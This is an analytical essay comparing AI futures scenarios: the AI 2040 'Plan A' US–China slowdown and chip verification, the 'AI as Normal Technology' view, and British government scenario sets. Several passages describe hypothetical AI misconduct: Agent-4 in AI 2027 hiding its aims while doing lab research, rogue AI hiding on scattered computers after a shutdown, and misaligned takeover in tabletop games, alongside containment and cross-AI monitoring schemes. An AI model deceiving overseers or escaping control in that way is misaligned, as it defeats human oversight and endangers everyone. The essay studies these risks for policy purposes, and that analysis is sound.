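Most of *AI 2040: Plan A* covers the transition that Amodei's essay leaves out. AI Futures Project published the scenario in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, describes it as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty".

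AI Futures Project recommends the agreement but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. As it explains at the start of the scenario, it predicts only what would follow if they did. Someone who doubts that China would sign is therefore questioning the plan's feasibility, not disputing a prediction such as the economic boom that follows. A few details mix recommendation and prediction. AI Futures Project thinks everyone in the world should eventually get an equal share of the proceeds, but in the story Americans get far more than foreigners because it thinks that is what would happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them.

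### From the 2028 election to the handover

In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that makes little difference. AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 election, and by then the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). In 2029 the new president proposes ending the AI race, and China accepts. Its leaders worry about unrest, lost jobs and rogue AI, and about what America might do if it reached superintelligence first.

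Both countries stop training new models for about six months while they trace each other's chips, but existing models stay available to customers. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined them in a body called the Consortium. Each member regulates its own companies, and the other members can see what those companies are doing.

Research resumes in 2030, more slowly and in public. Companies publish the logs of their training data centres, so anyone can see how they train each model and what values they try to give it. Customers' conversations stay private. The models' weights also stay secret, because anyone who had them could remove the training that makes a model refuse to help terrorists. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, because the research is public and no company is allowed to race ahead. The Consortium prefers progress to come from more chips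 rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it.

Output then rises by about 50% in 2032, compared with about 3% in a normal American year. Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours that an AI as good as a human expert is in effect an extra worker, and that the number of these workers can double once or twice a year as factories make more chips and robots. At first they are too few to matter much, but once they outnumber people, the whole economy grows at nearly the same rate as they do. Governments find such rapid growth destabilising, so they cap compute and robots and make companies buy permits for them, which limits growth to about one doubling a year. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or between seven and eight doublings.

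The permit fees pay for a citizen's dividend. In the version that Hamamoto read in October, each American adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People abroad get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The American payment rises 22-fold in three years, but even an economy that doubled every year would grow only eightfold, so the fees must take a much larger share of output by 2035.

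Few people still have jobs, though accounts differ on how few. 80,000 Hours says 8% of Americans have paid work in 2036–37, while Hamamoto reports an employment rate that falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. James Pethokoukis doubts that the economy could grow 50% in a year or that people would accept so little employment. *AI 2040* acknowledges that its numbers are uncertain. The safety measures would work much the same way with slower economic growth, but the politics might not, because voters are more likely to tolerate a slowdown in AI development if it makes them rich.

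In 2035 AI matches the top experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. Nobody has solved alignment, so safety depends on keeping the systems contained. AIs from different developers watch one another, and testers constantly try to break the defences. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades. Huge numbers of AIs work on alignment during the pause. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than humans might solve the problem in a few years. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain solves it in about two months. Plan A lets the pause continue if the work isn't finished.

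In the story the researchers succeed, and in 2040 regulators let progress towards superintelligence resume. People hand over so many institutions and machines to AI that they can no longer shut it down. Alexander describes an arrangement in which aligned AI has the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders still make policy. The plan keeps AI progress reversible for a decade, but nobody can undo this handover, so much depends on people being right in 2040 that alignment has worked.

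### The plans it competes with

AI 2040 also sketches other choices the president could make in 2029. Hamamoto summarises the authors' comparison of them. Lifland estimated the takeoff lengths and outcomes, and says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The last column gives the range of the authors' own odds.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
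|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the top company to spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
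| S | Seeks a worldwide halt | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not listed separately |

All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, so moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance by almost five points. If these figures are roughly right, Plan A would be worth promoting even if it is unlikely.

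AI 2040 expresses some sympathy for Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A. It prefers Plan A because it expects a complete halt to collapse within about a decade, and alignment researchers would have learned less in the meantime without more capable AI to study. Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after the two countries fell out over Ukraine. These precedents are also a problem for Plan A, which has to last eleven years.

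### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project calls its method scenario scrutiny. A writer tries to describe a plausible future in which a policy succeeds, asking at each point what happens next and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests. A policy that passes isn't necessarily good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a building firm, which helps weed out bad bids but doesn't mean the firm should get the contract.

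Liability law, which makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause, is one policy that does badly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between using a system that may be misaligned and letting China catch up. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, because nobody would be left to bring one if the system took over. The group accepts that liability could still help with smaller dangers.

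Scenario scrutiny also led the authors to add Plan A's crash programme for verification technology, which they call "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", and to change what they want governments to do now.

The authors have also run about 100 tabletop exercises. Most begin shortly before AI research is automated and turn into a race. In about ten, the players began with an informal US–China agreement to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average, though not always well. In roughly two of them, the countries limited compute but couldn't see what companies did with it. Alignment research made little progress, a new American government lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The players are guessing how leaders would behave, so the exercises are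 better at revealing ways to fail than at estimating how likely those failures are.

AI Futures Project admits that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, and readers may get stuck on incidental details. Writers can become more confident in a story while staying confused about the parts they skipped. They may also plan too narrowly around the one future they described, since people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it.

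### Tracing the chips

Verification starts with sales records. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) declare them first. Within a year the two governments account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Investigators can't trace about 1% of sales, but they find half of those chips in data centres visible on satellite images. To find the rest, governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Alexander instead has the two countries find 98.5% of existing chips.

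A hidden 1% would still be a lot of chips. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the total, 1% is 2.8 million.

Each country checks that the other is keeping to the pause by fitting its data centres with devices that detect new training. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices would cost a few billion dollars to develop and make, and that later ones would add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. Without the devices, inspectors could check that the chips were unplugged and cold, but then nobody could use the chips for anything.

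The authors also worked out how China might cheat, with smuggled chips in a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station. According to Astral Codex Ten, they estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. A rough check gives a similar answer. The authors reckon that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A company with 20% of the world's compute has 20 times as much as a covert project with 1%, so if the company would need one year, the covert project would need

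5^(log₁₀ 20) ≈ 8 years.

Starting with weaker AI would make that longer, and stealing research from the public projects would make it shorter.

Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a covert project could succeed in two years should expect an open race to take only a few months, and so should worry about the race even more. That is a good reason to prefer Plan A to Plan D, but it doesn't make the covert project less dangerous. If such a project needed only a small number of chips, a slowdown lasting until 2040 would give it plenty of time to succeed.

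### Mutually assured compute destruction

Slowing AI research creates a new danger because the world keeps building chips in the meantime. If the agreement broke down in 2033, companies could race with far more compute than they had in 2029. AI 2040 therefore proposes that the chips built after the agreement be destroyed if it fails, and calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

China builds its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could easily reach them, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, next to China. If a Chinese company starts a forbidden intelligence explosion, other countries see it in the public logs, protest and threaten sanctions. If China ignores them, American and Canadian forces move to seize the data centres in Canada, and China destroys its chips there so that the United States can't have them. The same then happens in reverse in Mongolia,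 which leaves both countries with roughly the compute they had before the agreement. The new chips also need regular codes from the rival country to keep running, so each side can disable the other's without sending troops.

This should deter cheating because a country that tried to race would lose the machines it needed to do so. The country that responds also expects to lose its own new data centres, so it has good reason not to respond this way over a trade dispute. The locations are meant to limit the violence, since a missile strike on data centres in Virginia could start a world war, but the loss of buildings in Mongolia might not.

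### What happens if nobody destroys the chips

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, compares the new chips to dry tinder. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, the speed-up is

5² = 25 times by 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times by 2040.

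An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Countries would also be more tempted to start one, since each might fear that a rival was about to do so.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the agreement. Davidson considers a pessimist who thinks extinction is 99% likely without it, and an optimist who puts the risk at 10%, expecting a shortage of compute to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion. The other figures in this table are illustrative.

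| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without the agreement | 99% | 10% |
| Risk if the agreement holds | 20% | 2% |
| Risk if it collapses and the new chips survive | 100% | 50% |
| Overall risk, if such a collapse has a 30% chance | 44% | 16% |
| Chance of collapse above which the agreement does harm | 99% | 17% |

The pessimist should accept the agreement even if it will probably fail, because a faster intelligence explosion can add at most one percentage point to a 99% risk. The optimist should accept it only if the agreement is unlikely to collapse or the chips really would be destroyed, because the extra compute could cause a rapid explosion that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The authors' estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover in a race range from 45% to 90%, which helps explain why they accept the danger.

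Davidson gives three reasons to doubt that the chips would be destroyed. Other countries might take days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The cheating country might have disabled the shutdown codes and sent troops to defend its data centres. Most importantly, the other side might decide not to act, because the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also stop a country from enforcing Plan A. Enforcement would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, since the cheating country could otherwise soon rebuild, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

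Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this worries him too. He replies that a sufficiently frightened country would destroy the chips whatever the consequences, and that if other countries weren't that frightened, the danger would probably be smaller. The world would also have had several more years of alignment research. His reply assumes that governments can judge the danger correctly within days or hours, but his greatest fear about Plan A is that regulators will mistakenly approve something dangerous.

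Davidson suggests the reverse, banning new chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that the safest kinds of AI may need ten times as much compute. Davidson accepts that the main drawback of his proposal is safety, since adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than changing the algorithms. Better algorithms are also more likely than better hardware to leak to covert projects. His best argument is that governments can add chips later if they start without them, but will be very reluctant to destroy chips they already have.

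He also worries that China would have little reason to destroy the chips. Before the agreement, America has about 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%. By 2040 they have 35% and 20%, and the algorithms are public, so China would be in a much stronger position than today if the agreement collapsed and the chips survived.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments watch and threaten one another, but has almost nothing on how they decide what to allow. Kokotajlo answers that they would bargain case by case, at least at first. He imagines a Chinese company working on AI that learns on the job, which could make existing alignment methods useless. America wants the work stopped, but the Chinese regulator considers it safe. America might impose tariffs, but would destroy the chips only if it were terrified.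 Bargaining of this kind would stop the most frightening projects but let moderately frightening ones go ahead.

That could work in 2030, when governments would have months to argue. It is less convincing for the late 2030s, when an unrestrained intelligence explosion might last a day, so governments would need to have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation and who responds.

*AI 2040 Plan A thread* points out that evidence is no use if the people in charge explain it away. Inspectors who count chips can't verify that an official will act on a warning. In one branch of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee has the safety team's memo and still votes to continue. Kokotajlo hopes that public research would make evidence harder to explain away, because rival companies would have an interest in exposing a dangerous project and outside scientists could check the regulator's reasoning. *Total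 research transparency would be nice* calls this transparency the main way regulation gets decided under the plan. It would make warnings harder to suppress, but Kokotajlo concedes that regulators could still get it wrong, most likely in the first years, and that anyone who fears this most should prefer Plan S.

### Whether governments would agree

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes the plan for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests. He adds that deliberately vulnerable data centres might cause a conflict instead of preventing one, because a government that expected to lose its chips anyway might strike first during a false alarm.

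Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, other countries would want the money and the influence. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might otherwise have no say in the technology. His reply addresses the location but not the risk of false alarms. Public logs would make honest mistakes rarer, but this safeguard would be least reliable in a crisis, when a government might suspect that a rival had tampered with the logs.

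China's consent is harder to explain. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't currently take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to want an agreement only if they change their minds about the danger or realise they can't catch up. Even then, chip smuggling could ruin an agreement, because China can't prove where its chips are if it doesn't know.

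The authors accept that all this is unlikely. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He also thinks that what is politically possible can change quickly, and points to the Trump administration, which opposed almost all AI regulation before it used export controls against Anthropic's models. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi tells people who call the plan impossible to find an alternative. That is a fair challenge only to people who accept that the danger is near, since others don't need an alternative.

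Some critics instead worry that the plan would work by giving governments too much power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the regulation would probably raise chip prices directly by a few per cent, when the price of a given amount of compute already falls by 30% a year. A reader of the launch post raised the possibility that an American government frightened enough to sign the agreement would simply take over the AI companies. Plan A needs many competing companies to keep power spread out, so a takeover would remove one of its main protections against a coup.

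### If AI research is automated first

In November, the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which is a problem for a plan that begins in 2029. In their description of Plan D, such a system appears in mid-2030 and superintelligence follows in early 2031. If the same steps began at the end of 2027, superintelligence would arrive in the second half of 2028, before the president who proposes the agreement takes office. Critics such as Tadepalli doubt that the last steps would happen that fast, but even a slower takeoff could be well under way before negotiations started.

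The two countries could still improvise by having inspectors check that data centres were switched off while engineers spent six to 18 months building the equipment for a proper agreement. In the tabletop exercises, governments quite often agree to an emergency shutdown of this kind, but usually too late. About four games ended with most of the world's data centres off, one or two secret government projects still running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI hiding on scattered computers.

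Kokotajlo now wishes the story had America regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. This could start sooner, and he thinks it would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy much of their progress from American ones. In August, according to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project suggested several such rules. One would make companies use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work that they publish. Another would let them automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the race would slow significantly if leading companies used about 10% of their compute for AI research instead of about half.

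Anthropic has since chosen to slow down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At that rate, postponing them by a year would take about 150 such delays. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the announcement doesn't bind its rivals.

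## AI as normal technology: slow spread through institutions

*AI 2040* assumes that superintelligence will arrive soon unless governments hold it back. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society already slows new technology down without a treaty. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations need that long to reorganise around it. It came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, by coincidence, and became its best-known rival.

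"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The paper says AI could eventually automate most mental work. But it treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control by fairly ordinary means, and it calls superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

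Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use them, and the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and daily life (diffusion). Narayanan gives an example of each in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | The cost of computing, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
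| Applications | An AI code editor | Errors that appear only in real use, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits and learn what to trust |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, training and the law |

AI applications develop slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect more data. But this took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars crash millions of times. Testing can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,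 looked accurate in development but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Adoption figures can also mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125–0.875%, which implies that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI (0.125 ÷ 0.5 = 0.25).

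"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, economists could still find little effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned the whole building around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy, and hire and train them differently. Each industry had to work this out by experiment.

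One weakness of the comparison is that a capable AI might help a firm reorganise, while an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. AI also reaches users over the internet as soon as a company releases it. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant release probably speeds up diffusion slightly, but they still think the hard part of diffusion comes after release. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day.

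### Work, control and harm

"AI as Normal Technology" describes a future in which people spend more of their working time telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. Factory work changed in a similar way when machines took over manual tasks and workers began monitoring and programming them. Some jobs also involve more than their titles suggest. A truck driver inspects the vehicle, secures the load, keeps food cold and deals with customers, and much of that is harder to automate than highway driving.

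Organisations stay in control of AI systems without approving every decision, because approving each one would lose most of the benefit. They audit systems before use, monitor them for odd behaviour, limit what each one can access, and install circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a set threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage these controls, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise, which had a worse safety record, lost its licence and later closed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that market forces didn't encourage such caution in social media, because the harm was hard to trace to a product.

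"AI as Normal Technology" predicts accidents, misuse, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, surveillance and damage to democracy. It calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. It argues that organisations won't trust an AI with important decisions until the AI has proved reliable in lesser ones, so an AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early.

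That is a good answer to the story of an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips, but a weaker one to *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 does excellent work and hides its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem" and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. OpenBrain's safety team does both in *AI 2027*, but the evidence isn't conclusive enough to settle the committee's vote.

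### Resilience or non-proliferation

Non-proliferation means limiting who can get powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, partly because harmful requests to a model often look the same as harmless ones. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and only the sender knows which. They would rather improve email filters, browsers and staff training than try to build a model that nobody can misuse.

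Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could enforce non-proliferation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, while the techniques for building AI are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *AI 2040* treats chips as the equivalent of uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that training gets cheaper every year, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres. They add that if only a few models existed, a flaw in one would affect everything built on it, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

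The best precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" comes from computer security. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders ended up using them to repair their own systems. Some earlier transitions were painful, though, and teenagers brought down major websites.

Slow diffusion doesn't protect against attackers because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing damage. Defences, however, do have to spread through institutions such as schools, hospitals and power grids, which need money, staff and new procedures. By May 2026 the American government had not acted even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules. If dangerous abilities become public within months and hospitals need years to prepare, slow diffusion favours the attacker. Temporary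 restrictions on new models could give defenders some time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that modest ones might help.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

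Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until then, whatever AI can't do holds up the rest. Suppose AI does a share *s* of a job 100 times faster and people do the remainder at their old speed. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

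1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ 100).

If AI does the automated part of a job 100 times faster, the whole job gets done about 2 times faster when half of it is automated, about 9 times faster when 90% is, and 100 times faster when all of it is. This arithmetic supports slow change for years and a sudden jump at the end. People who expect slow change and people who expect fast change disagree mainly about whether the last few per cent will be automated soon.

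They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI must not control critical systems today, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Both expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

The clearest test in the statement is whether strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. If it is, Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed. In their guide, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The statement promised further work on measures that could distinguish the two futures earlier.

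Two of the shared expectations now look wrong. The signatories thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI has already helped to prove famous mathematical conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. It is debatable whether mathematics is science and how independent the systems were, but this is far more than the statement led readers to expect. The signatories also thought that AI before strong AGI couldn't work alone for long periods. Six months later, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised the claim, since the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines and Google hadn't released the code. But they accepted the growing evidence that agents could work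 for very long periods, with little or no help, on certain kinds of task.

Both camps made these errors, so the errors don't give either much advantage over the other. Mathematics also fits the theory fairly well, because a computer can check a proof easily and a failed attempt harms no one. It fits less well with the essay's claim that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks.

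### Adoption and productivity in late 2026

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary by source. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the US Census Bureau's survey with figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, a company that sees its customers' payments. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) give the latest Census Bureau results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

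| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American businesses that used AI in the past two weeks, early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, firms with 250 or more staff | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% |
| Ramp | American businesses in its sample that paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that actively use AI | 69% |
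| McKinsey | Respondents worldwide whose organisation regularly uses AI, mid-2026 | Nearly 90% |

The census is the best guide to ordinary businesses, because Ramp's data cover only its own sample and over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The census figure was 17.3% in November 2025, so it is rising by about eight percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 90% around 2034. That is faster than electrification, but the survey counts a firm that used AI once in two weeks the same as one that has reorganised around AI. Figures from before and after 19 October may also not be comparable, because an executive order has made the Census Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since that date.

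Health care is above the average, at 27.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, which predicts delay in using AI to choose a treatment but not to type up a doctor's notes. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

AI's effects on employment and productivity are still small. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of American businesses said in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment, which fits the labour-market studies that found no widespread job losses. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That is under 4% of a 40-hour week, so if AI made those hours 25% more productive, their output would rise by less than 1%.

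US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. The first estimate, reported a month earlier in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 3.6%, so one revision added 1.3 points. Over the whole year productivity rose 2.4%, and since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 2.2% since 1947. One quarter can't show that AI has started to transform the economy, and the longer-term growth rates look normal. Workers' share of output was also the lowest since 1947, at 52.7%, but we can't tell from this figure whether AI contributed.

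These numbers are evidence against the view that AI would have remade the whole economy by now. They are little evidence against *AI 2027*, which also expects gradual diffusion before strong AGI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, makes the related objection that gradual early effects would not show that AI is like past technologies.

### Whether AI companies escape the speed limits

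Most of the barriers that slow the adoption of AI in a hospital or a court are low inside an AI company. Its staff are experts in the product, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Automated tests catch many mistakes quickly, and a failed experiment wastes computing time but injures nobody. The company doesn't need a regulator's approval to use a model on its own research. Few employers, if any, have a stronger reason to reorganise around AI. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that these differences matter, although extra chips may explain part of the increase.

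Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even AI that improves itself would meet limits outside the laboratory. They argue that better design can't replace trials of a drug or a new economic policy, and that both the benefits and the risks come when people put AI to use. This is convincing for medicine, given how long trials take. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a company can put a model to use internally. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does its damage while working on OpenBrain's own research, with access to the company's code and computers, and slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't prevent that.

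Slow institutions would interfere more with the next part of *AI 2027*, in which governments hand over factories and whole economic zones within about a year. But a military race drives the governments to do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. The speed limits are therefore least certain in the laboratory and the armed forces, the two places where the scenario depends on speed. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes both the speed limits and the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly.

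### What the account leaves open

Narayanan and Kapoor give few dates. They say that change will take decades, that 2027 will look much like 2025, and that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. When the *AI 2027* team asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they reply that such forecasts make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They have some reason for caution. As they point out in their guide, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was accurate about the technology but not about its social effects, and the social predictions in *AI 2027* have also done badly so far. But because they give so few dates, it would take a long time to find out that they were wrong.

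Narayanan and Kapoor do not name a level of ability at which their theory would fail. Strong AGI within a decade would refute it, but in the joint statement they treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings. A model that could outthink every researcher in its laboratory might therefore not qualify until it had also succeeded in the wider world, and the warning would then come late. They say in their guide that people may not recognize AGI even after someone has built it. They plan to turn their set of agent tests into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

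The largest gap in the argument is how people would control AI systems that outperform them. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly deny that the problem will arise, because people will have AI tools too. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But they concede that in chess, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. If engineering, law or military planning turned out to be like chess, a supervisor who overruled the AI would usually make the result worse, and firms that kept such supervisors would lose business to firms that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems watch the more capable ones, but they don't explain what an organisation should do once the simpler system can no longer follow the more capable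 one's work.

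## Sets of scenarios written for governments

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, a government that has prepared only for *AI 2027* will have prepared for the wrong future. Preparing only for slow adoption could be a worse mistake if AI advances as fast as *AI 2027* describes. Government planners often handle such uncertainty by writing several scenarios and asking how a policy would do in each, whereas *AI 2040* tests one plan in one scenario.

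### Why one story isn't enough

People tend to stay close to their first estimate of a risk even after they learn more, which psychologists call anchoring. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, warns that anchoring is more likely when a plan rests on a single scenario.

Writing more scenarios helps only if they differ. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental launch more likely. Even with a varied set, officials may settle on a favourite and find it harder to say how likely each future is. Montgomery and Nelson add that a government agency can make anchoring worse by commissioning stories about a particular threat, because readers then tend to overestimate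 it.

### Six uncertainties and five futures

The British Government Office for Science built its *AI Scenarios 2030* from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI but are hard to predict:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves and where it matches or beats people
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries lead, and who can use the best systems
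- **Security:** whether AI stays under control, and how much harm criminals and hostile states do with it
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much freedom they give it
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mainly replaces workers or helps them
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on common standards or fight over the technology

Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, and the ends mark the limits of what the Office considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 therefore means AI much better than that of 2026.

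Six five-point scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, far too many to write up. For its first set, in 2023, the Office used five uncertainties and considered only the two extremes of each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts reduced the remaining 13 to five by vote. The 2026 set revises those five.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
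|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
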